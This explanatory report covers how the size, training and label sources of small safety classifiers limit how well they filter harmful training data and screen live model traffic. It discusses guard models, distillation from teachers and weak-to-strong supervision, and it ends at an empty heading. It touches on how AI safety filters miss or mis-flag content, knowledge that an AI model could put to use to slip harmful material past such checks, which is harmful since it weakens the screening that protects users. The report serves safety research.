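# How the capability of a small filtering model limits the quality of safety data labels

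## How models label harmful text and how their errors are counted

Developers train large language models on enormous collections of web pages, scientific papers and code, and some of that text could help a reader do serious harm. Many developers therefore screen the text automatically before training, and also screen people's conversations with the finished model. A *labeler*, which can be a model or a person, decides whether a text is harmful. A *filter* combines a labeler with a threshold and an action, such as removing every document that scores above 0.9. For the largest jobs, the labeler is usually a small model that is cheap to run and much weaker than the model whose data it screens. Its mistakes limit how clean the data can get.

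In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more ordinary use of automated filtering, which removed sexual material and sensitive personal data from a pretraining corpus, the text from which a model does most of its learning. Filters for individual harms were still to come.

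Removing training data is one of three things a developer can do with a label. Another is to have a model rewrite the harmful passage and keep the rest. The third is to screen live traffic, blocking a user's request or the model's answer. Evidence from one use carries over to another only in part. A web page in a corpus is long and seldom written to fool a filter, while a live request is often short and sometimes is. A wrongly removed page costs the developer one page among millions, but a wrongly blocked request turns away a user with a legitimate question. Time matters too. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI held by Columbia University, suggests that a developer might run a guard model of 1 billion parameters in production and one of 27 billion offline, where nobody is waiting for an answer. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a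 model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

### Why the labeler is small

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of removing weapons-relevant biology from training data, used a pretraining corpus of 409,935,485 documents, or about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. A labeler with 70 billion parameters would need about 7 × 10²² operations to read that corpus once, more than twice the 3.1 × 10²² used to train the study's 6.9-billion-parameter model.

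The team instead chose ModernBERT-large, a 395-million-parameter model. Running it on all the data would have taken a little over 1% of the training compute. The team ran it only on text that a keyword list had flagged, and the whole filter used less than 1%.

A labeler of a given size adds a smaller share to the training compute when a developer trains a bigger model. Training took about eight operations per parameter per token in this study, so a labeler as large as the model in training would add about a quarter to the training compute, and one a hundredth of that size would add about a quarter of a percent. Those figures leave out the compute a prompted model uses to reread the written policy with every document and to write any reasoning before it answers. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) judged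 the company's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet "computationally too expensive" for a full corpus and scanned it with a much smaller model.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a small classifier to score a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens for harmfulness, which took about 579 GPU-hours. A 35-billion-parameter model then wrote a short comment on each of 51.4 million documents, which took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as training the paper's own 3-billion-parameter model. Writing a comment takes more compute than giving a label, so the comparison overstates how much compute a large labeler would need, though probably not by enough to change the decision to use a small one.

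Developers can use larger models to label smaller datasets. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the team behind the Apertus model labelled its whole fine-tuning set, the curated examples used after pretraining, with a classifier built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B.

### The kinds of labeler, from cheap to expensive

Of the labeling methods, a keyword list takes the least computation. O'Brien and colleagues compiled 6,178 technical terms and passed any document containing two or more of them to a second check. Ordinary processors can do these lookups, and about 92% of the pretraining documents needed no second check. Chen and colleagues tried a variant that scores a document by how densely the names of dangerous things occur in it. Neither method accounts for what the document says about those things.

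A bag-of-words classifier learns from labelled examples how strongly each word, or each pair of neighbouring words, indicates harm, and adds up the evidence. It ignores word order beyond those pairs. Chen and colleagues built one with fastText and reported that it used orders of magnitude less compute than even a small language model.

An encoder reads a passage in both directions at once and represents each word using the words around it. This helps it distinguish a medical "virus" from a computer virus. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, the encoder outputs a score rather than text. ModernBERT-large is an encoder that can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, so O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk's score crossed the threshold.

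Guard models are language models trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard set the pattern of reading a list of hazard categories along with the conversation, then generating a verdict that names any categories violated. Most current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor to run at a usable speed, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). Some are smaller, such as the 0.8-billion-parameter model in the *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) family, which is meant to check every request. The family's other model has 4 billion parameters and is meant for servers that can tolerate a short delay or for a second look at borderline cases.

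The option that uses the most compute is to give a large general model a written policy and ask whether a text violates it. Developers can then change the policy by editing the instructions, whereas a trained classifier would need new examples and retraining. OpenAI offers open models made for this, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the company's internal version used up to 16% of total compute in some product launches. OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to decide which content the larger model should review.

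### Misses, false flags and the rarity of harm

A *miss* is a harmful item that the labeler marks harmless (a false negative). A *false flag* is a harmless item that it marks harmful (a false positive). *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The *false-flag rate* is easy to confuse with precision, but it has a different denominator: it is the share of all harmless items that the filter flags. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

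F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + misses + false flags).

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-flag rate catches 950 harmful documents and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of the 10,940 documents it removes, 950 are harmful, so its precision is about 8.7% despite its high recall and low false-flag rate.

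The labeler is not to blame for most of this. Harm is rare, and a small fraction of a very large number is still large. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, gives the general formula. With recall R, false-flag rate f and a share r of harmful items,

precision = R·r / (R·r + f·(1 − r)).

Precision changes with the harmful share r, while recall and the false-flag rate stay the same as long as the items themselves stay similar. On a test set that is half harmful, the same hypothetical filter would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97, compared with an F1 of 0.16 on the corpus. Readers can therefore learn little about a filter from a published F1 unless they know how much of the test set was harmful.

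In practice the labeler gives each document a score, and the developer picks the *threshold* above which a document counts as harmful. Lowering it catches more harm and flags more harmless text. For the same invented corpus, three settings might look like this:

| Threshold | Recall | False-flag rate | Missed | Falsely flagged | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 0.04 |
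| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 0.16 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44.5% | 0.57 |

The high threshold has by far the best F1 but lets through twenty times as many harmful documents as the low one. F1 counts a miss and a false flag as equally bad. This is strange if the missed document describes a weapon and the falsely flagged one is a lecture on cell biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mostly used the threshold that maximised F1. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and flagged anything ModernBERT scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

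A badly placed threshold can also make a good labeler look poor. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study of a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, found that the service's risk scores perfectly separated harmful English messages about gambling from harmless ones. Yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages. A different threshold would have caught them without a larger model.

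In the same study, precision falls when harmful messages are rare. For social engineering, messages that manipulate people into giving up money or access, the service had 92.5% recall and a 4.3% false-flag rate. Its precision was 95.7% on a test set that was about half harmful. If one message in a hundred were harmful, its precision would be about 18% by the formula. Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound for that case, which allows for the small sample, is 8.3%.

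Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 re-examine 975 documents that their small classifier for filtering pretraining data had given the highest of six severity scores. The larger model gave 2.7% of them the same score and rated 61% benign. If the larger model's ratings are correct, the classifier was wrong nearly every time it gave the highest score, though some of the remaining documents were harmful to a lesser degree.

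That audit covered only flagged documents, so it could not measure how much harmful text scored below the threshold. This gap is common, and filling it takes a lot of reading. In the invented corpus, at the middle threshold, the 50 misses are among 989,060 documents that the filter passed, so someone reading those at random would find about one miss in every 20,000. Precision is easy to check on real data because few documents are flagged. Recall figures nearly always come from assembled test sets, and they are reliable only to the extent that those sets resemble the corpus.

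### WMDP, the usual yardstick

Test material for weapons-related knowledge often comes from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Subject experts wrote the questions, which cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but not dangerous itself, so researchers can publish their results openly. The biology part comes with one set of 24,453 papers on the proxy topics and another of 66,360 on general biology.

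The papers supply labelled examples for training and testing a filter, while the questions measure what a model knows after training on the filtered data. A low score on the questions is therefore evidence about the whole process and only indirectly about the labeler.

On a test drawn from WMDP papers and variations on them, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had 98% recall and 58% precision. Precision dropped to 44% when they added web documents labelled by a larger model to the test. Almost all the expert-labelled material is scientific papers, but hazardous knowledge could also appear in a lecture transcript or a forum post, so the team had a model rewrite papers in other formats. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated harmful ones by having a model answer WMDP questions, and harmless ones from the chemistry and biology questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge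 exam for language models. They later suspected that real pretraining text differs from such answers.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. Even without such shortcuts, the test measures factual recall, and building a weapon takes much more than that.

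### Three meanings of "capability"

A labeler can be weak because it has few parameters, knows little about the subject, or has not been trained well for the labelling task. A model can have one of these weaknesses without the others, though people often use "small model" to mean all three together.

Rathi and Radford tested several small models at marking which tokens in a text are medical, using the same labelled examples for each. ModernBERT-large reached an F1 of 0.794 on their validation set. A 65-million-parameter encoder they pretrained on educational web pages, a sixth of the size, reached 0.808. A pair of 61-million-parameter models, one reading forwards and one backwards, reached 0.830. Making half of the pair's pretraining text medical papers added only 0.004 and slightly lowered the score on a separate test of web pages, so this is weak evidence that subject knowledge helps. Enlarging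 the same design to 224 million parameters raised the score to 0.856. Adding parameters therefore helped when the design stayed the same, but small models with better design and pretraining still beat a much larger one. These findings may not hold for harm, which is a fuzzier category than medicine.

Training for the task can also outweigh size. On OpenAI's internal test of applying several policies at once, the gpt-oss-safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking, a general model that OpenAI treats as much larger. OpenAI has also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters, came within 1.7 points of the best average F1 on harmful prompts in a comparison of guard models that included one with 27 billion. In Chen and colleagues' test, a small fine-tuned model scored an F1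 of 0.94, and a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96. The two models differed in both size and training, so the narrow gap does not show how much either mattered.

Subject knowledge is the hardest of the three to isolate. The clearest sign of its effect comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters that screen conversations with Claude. The filters falsely flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. The same filters were used in both cases, and only the difficulty of the chemistry changed. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, but larger models also tend to know more chemistry, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of subject knowledge.

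## Where a small filter's training labels come from

Pretraining gives a small encoder some grasp of biology, but the encoder needs labelled examples to learn which biology a developer wants to remove. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often have a larger language model label all or part of the training set instead. The source of the labels is called the *teacher*, the small model that trains on them is the *student*, and the procedure is *distillation*.

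### How a student learns, and which errors it copies

Training usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects a sample of texts, often around a hundred thousand.
2. The teacher marks each text as harmful (q = 1) or harmless (q = 0).
3. The student reads a text and outputs a probability p that it is harmful. A loss function measures the distance between p and the teacher's label, usually as −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).
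4. An optimiser adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next batch of texts.
5. The developer checks the student on labelled texts kept out of training, picks a threshold, and runs the student on the whole corpus.

The loss compares the student's score with the teacher's label, whether or not that label is correct. If the student cannot tell the texts in a group apart, it will give them all roughly the same score. The average loss is lowest when that score equals the share of the group that the teacher labelled harmful. If every text in the group is harmful and the teacher mislabels a random 20% of them, the student will score them all near 0.8, including the ones the teacher got wrong. A threshold of 0.5 then classifies every text as harmful, so the student is more accurate than its teacher on this group.

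Now suppose the teacher's only errors come from labelling every lecture transcript harmless. The student can easily distinguish a transcript from a journal article, so it learns to score transcripts close to zero. This reproduces the teacher's error in full, and training on more transcripts labelled the same way would only reinforce it. Whether an error counts as random therefore depends on the student. If the error follows a rule too subtle for the student to detect, it will average out like random noise.

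Random labelling errors still do some damage because they pull the student's scores towards the middle. If a teacher mislabelled a random 5% of harmless texts, an ideal student would score harmless texts at about 0.05. The threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used would then flag all of them.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared random and patterned label errors using BERT, an older encoder that ModernBERT descends from. They took 108,000 news texts on four topics and made 70% of the labels wrong at random. Accuracy fell by only about 10%. This small drop makes sense because the correct label was still the most common, at 30% compared with about 23% for each wrong label.

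The team also trained on short news texts in Hausa that simple rules had labelled. One rule assigned a text to the topic "Africa" if it named an African country or capital. About half of the rule-made labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels. Some of that gap may come from the small size of the Hausa set, which had only about 2,000 training examples. But the training records suggest that the pattern in the errors also contributed. BERT's loss stayed high on randomly wrong labels, which made them easy to tell from correct ones, but BERT fitted the rule-made errors about as quickly as the correct labels.

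Training methods designed for noisy labels added less than 4% in the random case and less than 1.5% in the rule-made case. All of these results depend on stopping training early, because BERT eventually memorises even random errors. A follow-up, *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), treated the random case as settled and tested only errors that depend on the text.

*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives a related limit for a teacher that itself learned from imperfect data. Let R(c, c′) be the share of items of class c that this data labels as c′. The teacher predicts correctly if, for every wrong class c′,

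R(c, c) > R(c, c′) + a fixed margin.

A student that trains on the teacher's single best label needs the same condition, so distillation adds no protection. If the student trains on the teacher's two most likely labels instead, the margin disappears. That could help a filter that sorts text into several hazard categories, but it cannot help one that only separates harmful from harmless, because the teacher's two most likely labels would always be the only two available.

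### The 198,184 examples behind one biology filter

The ModernBERT filter in *Deep Ignorance* is the best-documented public case. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on documents from three sources, where "harmful" means containing the proxy knowledge that WMDP covers:

| Source | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert-selected WMDP papers | 15,231 | 59,041 | 74,272 |
| Rewrites of papers by a Llama model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 64,376 |
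| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 59,536 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 198,184 |

The expert-selected papers have the best labels, but a student trained on them alone could do well just by treating topic words as a sign of harm. WMDP used keywords to keep papers on the sensitive topics out of its general-biology set, so the data has few harmless papers that mention those topics.

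O'Brien and colleagues worried more about format. A student model trained almost entirely on scientific papers might miss the same knowledge when it appeared in another format, so they took three countermeasures.

In one step, the team had a model rewrite every harmful paper, and a sample of the harmless ones, as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. The instructions for lectures and articles told the model to keep all technical terms and numerical data. The rewrites kept the labels of their source papers, so if the model dropped the sensitive details anyway, the result was a harmless text labelled harmful. The team also kept all versions of a paper in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the student could have scored well on the test by recognising papers it had trained on.

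Another was to add documents on other subjects, including economics, physics, law and offensive cybersecurity, as harmless examples. The cybersecurity documents count as harmless here because the filter is only meant to detect a certain kind of biology.

For the third, the team had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged, and divided them among the training, validation and test sets. These documents probably do the most to fill the gap in the expert set, because they all contain technical terms from the list, yet the large model labeled nearly nine in ten harmless.

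The web labels reflect both the large model's own tendencies and its instructions. The team prompted Llama to label borderline text harmful and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID. An instruction that applies to every document produces systematic errors, the kind a student model copies. The team later reviewed what the filter had removed and found that non-technical articles about the pandemic were a common type of false positive. The prompt may have contributed to this, although it mentioned only technical text. A training set full of virology papers would also push the student toward flagging these articles.

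Only about 10% of the harmful examples are documents published on the web. Another 68% are rewrites, so most of the harmful training text that wasn't in the format of a journal paper was a Llama model's version of a lecture, exam or article. The test set has nearly the same mix, so a good score on it is little evidence of how well the filter handles kinds of text missing from all three sources, such as text in other languages. The team trained the filter only on English, and the documents the filter removed included a set of French translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring.

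Making the training examples took about two-thirds of all the compute the team attributed to filtering. Running the trained filter took 29%, and training it took about 2%. Labelling the web documents with Llama 3.3 70B took 4.45 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/1,600 of what the same model would need to process the whole pretraining corpus once. Generating the rewrites took another 1.33 × 10²⁰ operations.

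The compute figure for the rewrites is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about which model wrote them. Its data description names Llama 3.1 8B, but its compute estimates and prompt list name Llama 3.3 70B. If the 8B model wrote them, the rewrites took about a ninth of the stated compute, and the share of compute used to make examples falls to roughly 40%.

### Coarse labels and weak teachers

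A developer may not have expert papers, or a teacher that knows the subject well. Rathi and Radford tested how much worse the labels can get before the student performs worse. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary. Virology and neurology count as medicine, while psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy do not. A filter for real hazards also has to learn a policy with debatable boundaries.

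Rathi and Radford's main filter labels individual tokens, and no ready-made collection of medical tokens existed, so they made one from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity on each token into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They had Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, then discarded those with unreliable descriptions, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded very strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

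Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would have been far too expensive, so the researchers labelled a sample and trained small student models on 8.2 million tokens from it. They knew the labels had systematic errors and wanted the students to be more accurate than their labels. They therefore froze each small language model and trained only a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, because a probe has little capacity to memorise odd labels. The published F1 scores cannot fully show whether this worked. The labels used for scoring came from the same process, so a student that corrected a systematic error would score lower.

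In the coarse-label test, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or whole sentences, and every token inherited the label of the text around it. Many of these token labels must have been wrong, because only about half of the tokens in pretraining documents flagged as medical were medical by the finer method. Students trained on the coarse labels still scored only slightly worse than students trained on token labels. Rathi and Radford also used the coarse-label students to filter pretraining data, and trained language models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. This filtering still removed medical ability effectively, but it fell further behind filtering with the token-label students as the language models grew.

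A likely explanation is that errors in the document labels average out. A word like "the" inherits the medical label in some documents and the non-medical label in others, so the student learns that it carries little information. "Catheter" appears almost only in medical documents, so the student learns to associate it with the medical label. Document labels are often wrong about particular tokens, but most of those errors do not form a pattern that misleads the student. If so, a developer who can get reliable document labels may not need expensive token labels.

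The other test reversed the usual arrangement and had a small teacher label data for a larger student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this kind of training at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, and measured how much of the gap the weak labels had closed:

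share recovered = (student − teacher) / (student with correct labels − teacher).

When a teacher model at the level of GPT-2 labelled training data for GPT-4, the student, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language benchmarks between the teacher's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels. When the task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Students often agreed with their teachers more frequently than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes.

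*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and the training objective. According to the paper, a student that trains for too long also starts to fit the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues saw this when the teacher was much smaller than the student. The student's accuracy often peaked and then dropped before it had gone through the data once.

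Rathi and Radford trained a 13-million-parameter teacher on up to half of their labelled examples, had it label the other half, and trained a 224-million-parameter student on those labels. The student beat its teacher on tokens but did consistently worse on documents. Copying alone cannot explain the result on documents, since a perfect copy of the teacher would have performed equally well.

The number of examples may be part of the reason. Half of the training set is about 4 million tokens but only 64,000 documents, so the document student had far fewer labels to average over. A tiny model's errors on documents may also follow simple patterns that a larger model easily learns. The experiment covers one topic and one model design and does not settle which explanation is right.

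The document result is only weak evidence against the *Deep Ignorance* filter, which judges whole documents but learned from experts and a much larger model. It is stronger evidence against trying to save money by having an old small filter label the training data for a new, larger one. Rathi and Radford point out that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and that developers of the largest models will find it harder to get teachers that are so much more capable than the models they are training.

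### How close students come to a guard model

Distillation can also make a guard model small enough to run without a graphics processor. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher. It labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, sorting them into seven hazard categories or marking them safe. The labelling took about 7.9 hours with a compressed version of the teacher that fits on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

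The team then tested the teacher and students on 6,361 prompts whose labels came from the original benchmarks, not the teacher. If the teacher had labeled the test prompts, the scores would have measured only how well each student imitated Llama Guard. Macro-F1 in the table is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the seven categories. Every model used a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, standard prompts | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | Recall | False-flag rate |
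| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The students perform nearly as well as the teacher. The differences on adversarial prompts are within the margin of error, and the teacher leads by about 0.05 on standard prompts. The Qwen student wrongly flagged 23 of 600 harmless prompts and the teacher flagged 29, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

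DistilBERT flags more of the harmful prompts than its teacher, but it also flags more than twice as many harmless ones, so it may just be more likely to flag any prompt. The training method encourages this by giving extra weight to examples of rare categories. When the team removed that weighting from a smaller student, recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0% on the same labels. A student's balance of misses and false flags therefore depends on the training method as well as the teacher.

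The students fall further behind the teacher in some categories. For physical harm, which includes instructions for weapons, the teacher's F1 on standard prompts is 0.775, and the two students in the table score about 0.70. For harmful medical, legal or financial advice, DistilBERT scores 0.309 and the teacher scores 0.416. The smallest encoder, with 22 million parameters, flagged 20.7% of harmless prompts. Compressing the Qwen student to run on an ordinary processor lowered its macro-F1 on standard prompts from 0.503 to 0.467.

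The students reproduce some patterns in the teacher's labels. Llama Guard, the teacher, assigned two categories to only 13 of the 25,997 harmful prompts in the main training set, and the Qwen student never did so on the test prompts. Llama Guard also often failed to flag personal data, and it marked some prompts as safe in datasets that contain only harmful ones. The team corrected these labels before training. The corrections changed the scores of a small test student by no more than chance would, but they affected under 3% of the examples, and the team could fix only the errors it had noticed.

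All of the models did badly on harmful advice, with an F1 of roughly 0.20 across the full benchmark. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is badly defined, because models of very different sizes and designs all fail on it. They may be right, but the students all learned from the same teacher, so they would share its failures even if the category were clear. Testing students of a different teacher could separate the two explanations. It is also unknown whether a larger teacher would have produced better students, because the team could not run candidate teachers above 8 billion parameters efficiently on its hardware.

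## What a larger model adds to harm detection

To isolate the effect of a labeler's size, researchers have to train models of several sizes on the same examples and test them on the same texts. Comparisons of off-the-shelf guard models can use the same test texts but can't control the training, because each company uses its own data and policy. A few experiments control the training. In most of them, the larger models detected harm better, though the gain was often smaller than the gain from changing the training or instructions.

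### Five sizes and one training set

The cleanest comparison of model sizes is in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained five models from one family to recognise prompts that seek information about biological weapons. Running the four smaller models costs about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much as running the largest. Each model trained for one pass on the same 70,000 or so synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models generated the prompts from a written policy, and the team then altered them, for example by translating them.

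The harmful half of the test had about 6,500 prompts. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions, altered partly in ways also used in the training set and partly in new ways. The other 2,500 came from outside testers who had succeeded in getting harmful answers from a Claude model. Many of the harmless prompts looked harmful, so the false-flag rates are higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

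The team scored each classifier by *log-space AUROC*. An ordinary ROC curve plots recall against the false-flag rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under that curve. Nine-tenths of the area lies at false-flag rates above 10%, which no developer would accept. Cunningham and colleagues kept only the stretch from 0.1% to 10% and spaced it logarithmically, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. If R(f) is the recall at false-flag rate f, and a perfect classifier is to score 1, the measure is

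score = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ R(f) / f df, taken from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1.

A hypothetical classifier with 50% recall at false-flag rates below 1% and 90% recall above that would score 0.70. With even spacing over the same range, it would score 0.86, and the score would hardly reflect its weakness at low false-flag rates, which are the ones that matter when harm is rare.

On this measure, detection improved with model size. The weakest results came from a model that cost 0.6% as much as the largest, which did best. A model at 25% of the cost came fairly close to the largest, so the last fourfold increase in cost improved detection only modestly.

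The performance gap between small and large models also reflects pretraining, because the smaller models were pretrained on less text, roughly in proportion to their number of parameters. Cunningham and colleagues point out that small models pretrained for longer, or distilled from a larger one, would do better than theirs did. A developer who pretrains a small labeler for longer might therefore see a narrower gap.

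### What one retrained layer can do

The same experiment gives a clue to what the extra size is for. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each refining the numerical representation from the layer below. Cunningham and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the largest model on the 70,000 prompts. The resulting classifier slightly outperformed the separate model that costs 25% as much as the largest.

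The classifier adds little compute because the large model already has to read the user's prompt to answer it. The classifier shares that work up to the last layer and then branches off. It also needs a short added question about whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, which it completes with "harmful" or "not". The paper estimates the extra compute at about 4% of the large model's, but the figure is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's real dimensions confidential.

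Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining only the last one. If small classifiers did worse because they had too few trainable parameters, retraining more layers should have helped. More likely, the large model's frozen layers already represent the difference between a dangerous biology question and a harmless one, while a small model's representation is too coarse for any final layer to recover that difference.

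Results from an even simpler classifier, a linear probe on the large model's internal activity, support this account. A probe adds about 0.1% to the compute, by the paper's estimate, and the best probes performed between the separate models that add 2% and 9%.

But how a probe combines its readings matters a lot. One version averaged the activity over the whole prompt and did worse than the smallest of the five models. Another, trained the same way, was among the best. It scored each token separately, kept a running average in which each new score counted for half, and used the highest value of that average. Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage, and a large model's finer representation doesn't prevent this. The chunk-by-chunk scoring in *Deep Ignorance* also avoids this problem.

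On held-out prompts of the same kind as the training set, the retrained-layer classifiers had much higher loss than fully trained models with equal test results. Their loss was close to that of much smaller models that did far worse on the test. Cunningham and colleagues infer that a larger underlying model generalises better to unfamiliar inputs, and that performance on familiar inputs does not reflect this.

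That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the prompts and the metric. Loss penalises a classifier for giving a correct answer with too little confidence, whereas log-space AUROC depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. A classifier with one trained layer might therefore rank prompts well but still have a high loss because its confidence is too low. Scoring the familiar prompts by AUROC as well would settle the question. Either way, a developer who chose among these classifiers by their loss on familiar examples could easily have picked a worse one.

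Little of this compute saving applies to filtering pretraining data. A large trained model already processes every prompt when a company screens live traffic. Since no such model is already processing the documents in a corpus, a probe on a large model would take nearly as much compute as running the whole model. The experiment also covered only one hazard and tested only prompts. The team did not attack these classifiers directly, which it says would be necessary before deployment.

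### Borderline cases gain more than clear ones

*Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison, but its guard models label *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step text that some models write before answering. A trace can contain dangerous material even if the final answer is a refusal.

The labels have three levels. Level 0 is safe. Level 1 is harmful, meaning the trace contains details someone could act on, such as step-by-step instructions. Level 0.5, "potentially harmful", is for a trace that responds to a harmful request with partial or conceptual information. It hints at a method but leaves out the details needed to carry it out. According to an appendix, the information must also be meaningful for misuse but fall short of Level 1 in specificity, completeness, severity or actionability.

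Three researchers labelled each test trace independently, and the team dropped any trace that received three different labels, so level 0.5 does not stand for disagreement among the labellers.

The team trained six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, in the same way on 7,000 labelled traces. Each model learned to write an analysis before its verdict, so even the smallest takes several seconds per trace.

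| Parameters | Overall F1 | Accuracy on Level 0.5 | Seconds per trace | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 0.801 | 65.4% | 9.3 | 0.9 GB |
| 1.5 billion | 0.848 | not reported | 10.3 | 2.9 GB |
| 3 billion | 0.873 | 76.8% | 13.0 | 5.8 GB |
| 7 billion | 0.885 | 81.2% | 14.0 | 14.2 GB |
| 32 billion | 0.895 | 83.7% | 22.6 | 61.0 GB |
| 72 billion | 0.901 | not reported | 30.3 | 135.4 GB |

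Overall F1 rises by 0.072 as the model grows from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but by only 0.028 over the next 24-fold increase in size. Accuracy on Level 0.5 traces keeps improving for longer. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 23.2% of these traces and the 32-billion-parameter model mislabelled 16.3%, about 30% fewer.

Part of the reason is that clear cases leave little room for improvement. A separate 3-billion-parameter model that the team built on Llama correctly labelled 98.9% of the Level 1 traces and 81.7% of the Level 0.5 traces. Overall F1 mixes the two groups, and the paper's usual scoring counts both levels as unsafe, so labelling a Level 0.5 trace as Level 1 does not lower F1, although it counts as an error in the accuracy column.

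Li and colleagues also examined the borderline traces that the model misclassified. The ones it called safe often involved deception or misinformation, which a reader needs outside knowledge to recognize. The ones it called fully harmful often involved cybersecurity and were framed as teaching or simulation. Both kinds of error are relevant to dual-use science, but the test's ten risk categories are broad, such as violence, fraud and prohibited items, so the results provide little evidence about technical papers.

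The flattening may also reflect the labels. A vote among three models of 24 to 72 billion parameters produced nearly all of the training labels, so a 72-billion-parameter model was trained on labels from models no larger than itself. The human test labels are imperfect too. Agreement among the three researchers was 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so even a flawless labeler would lose some points when scored against their labels.

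### Instructions, examples and fine-tuning

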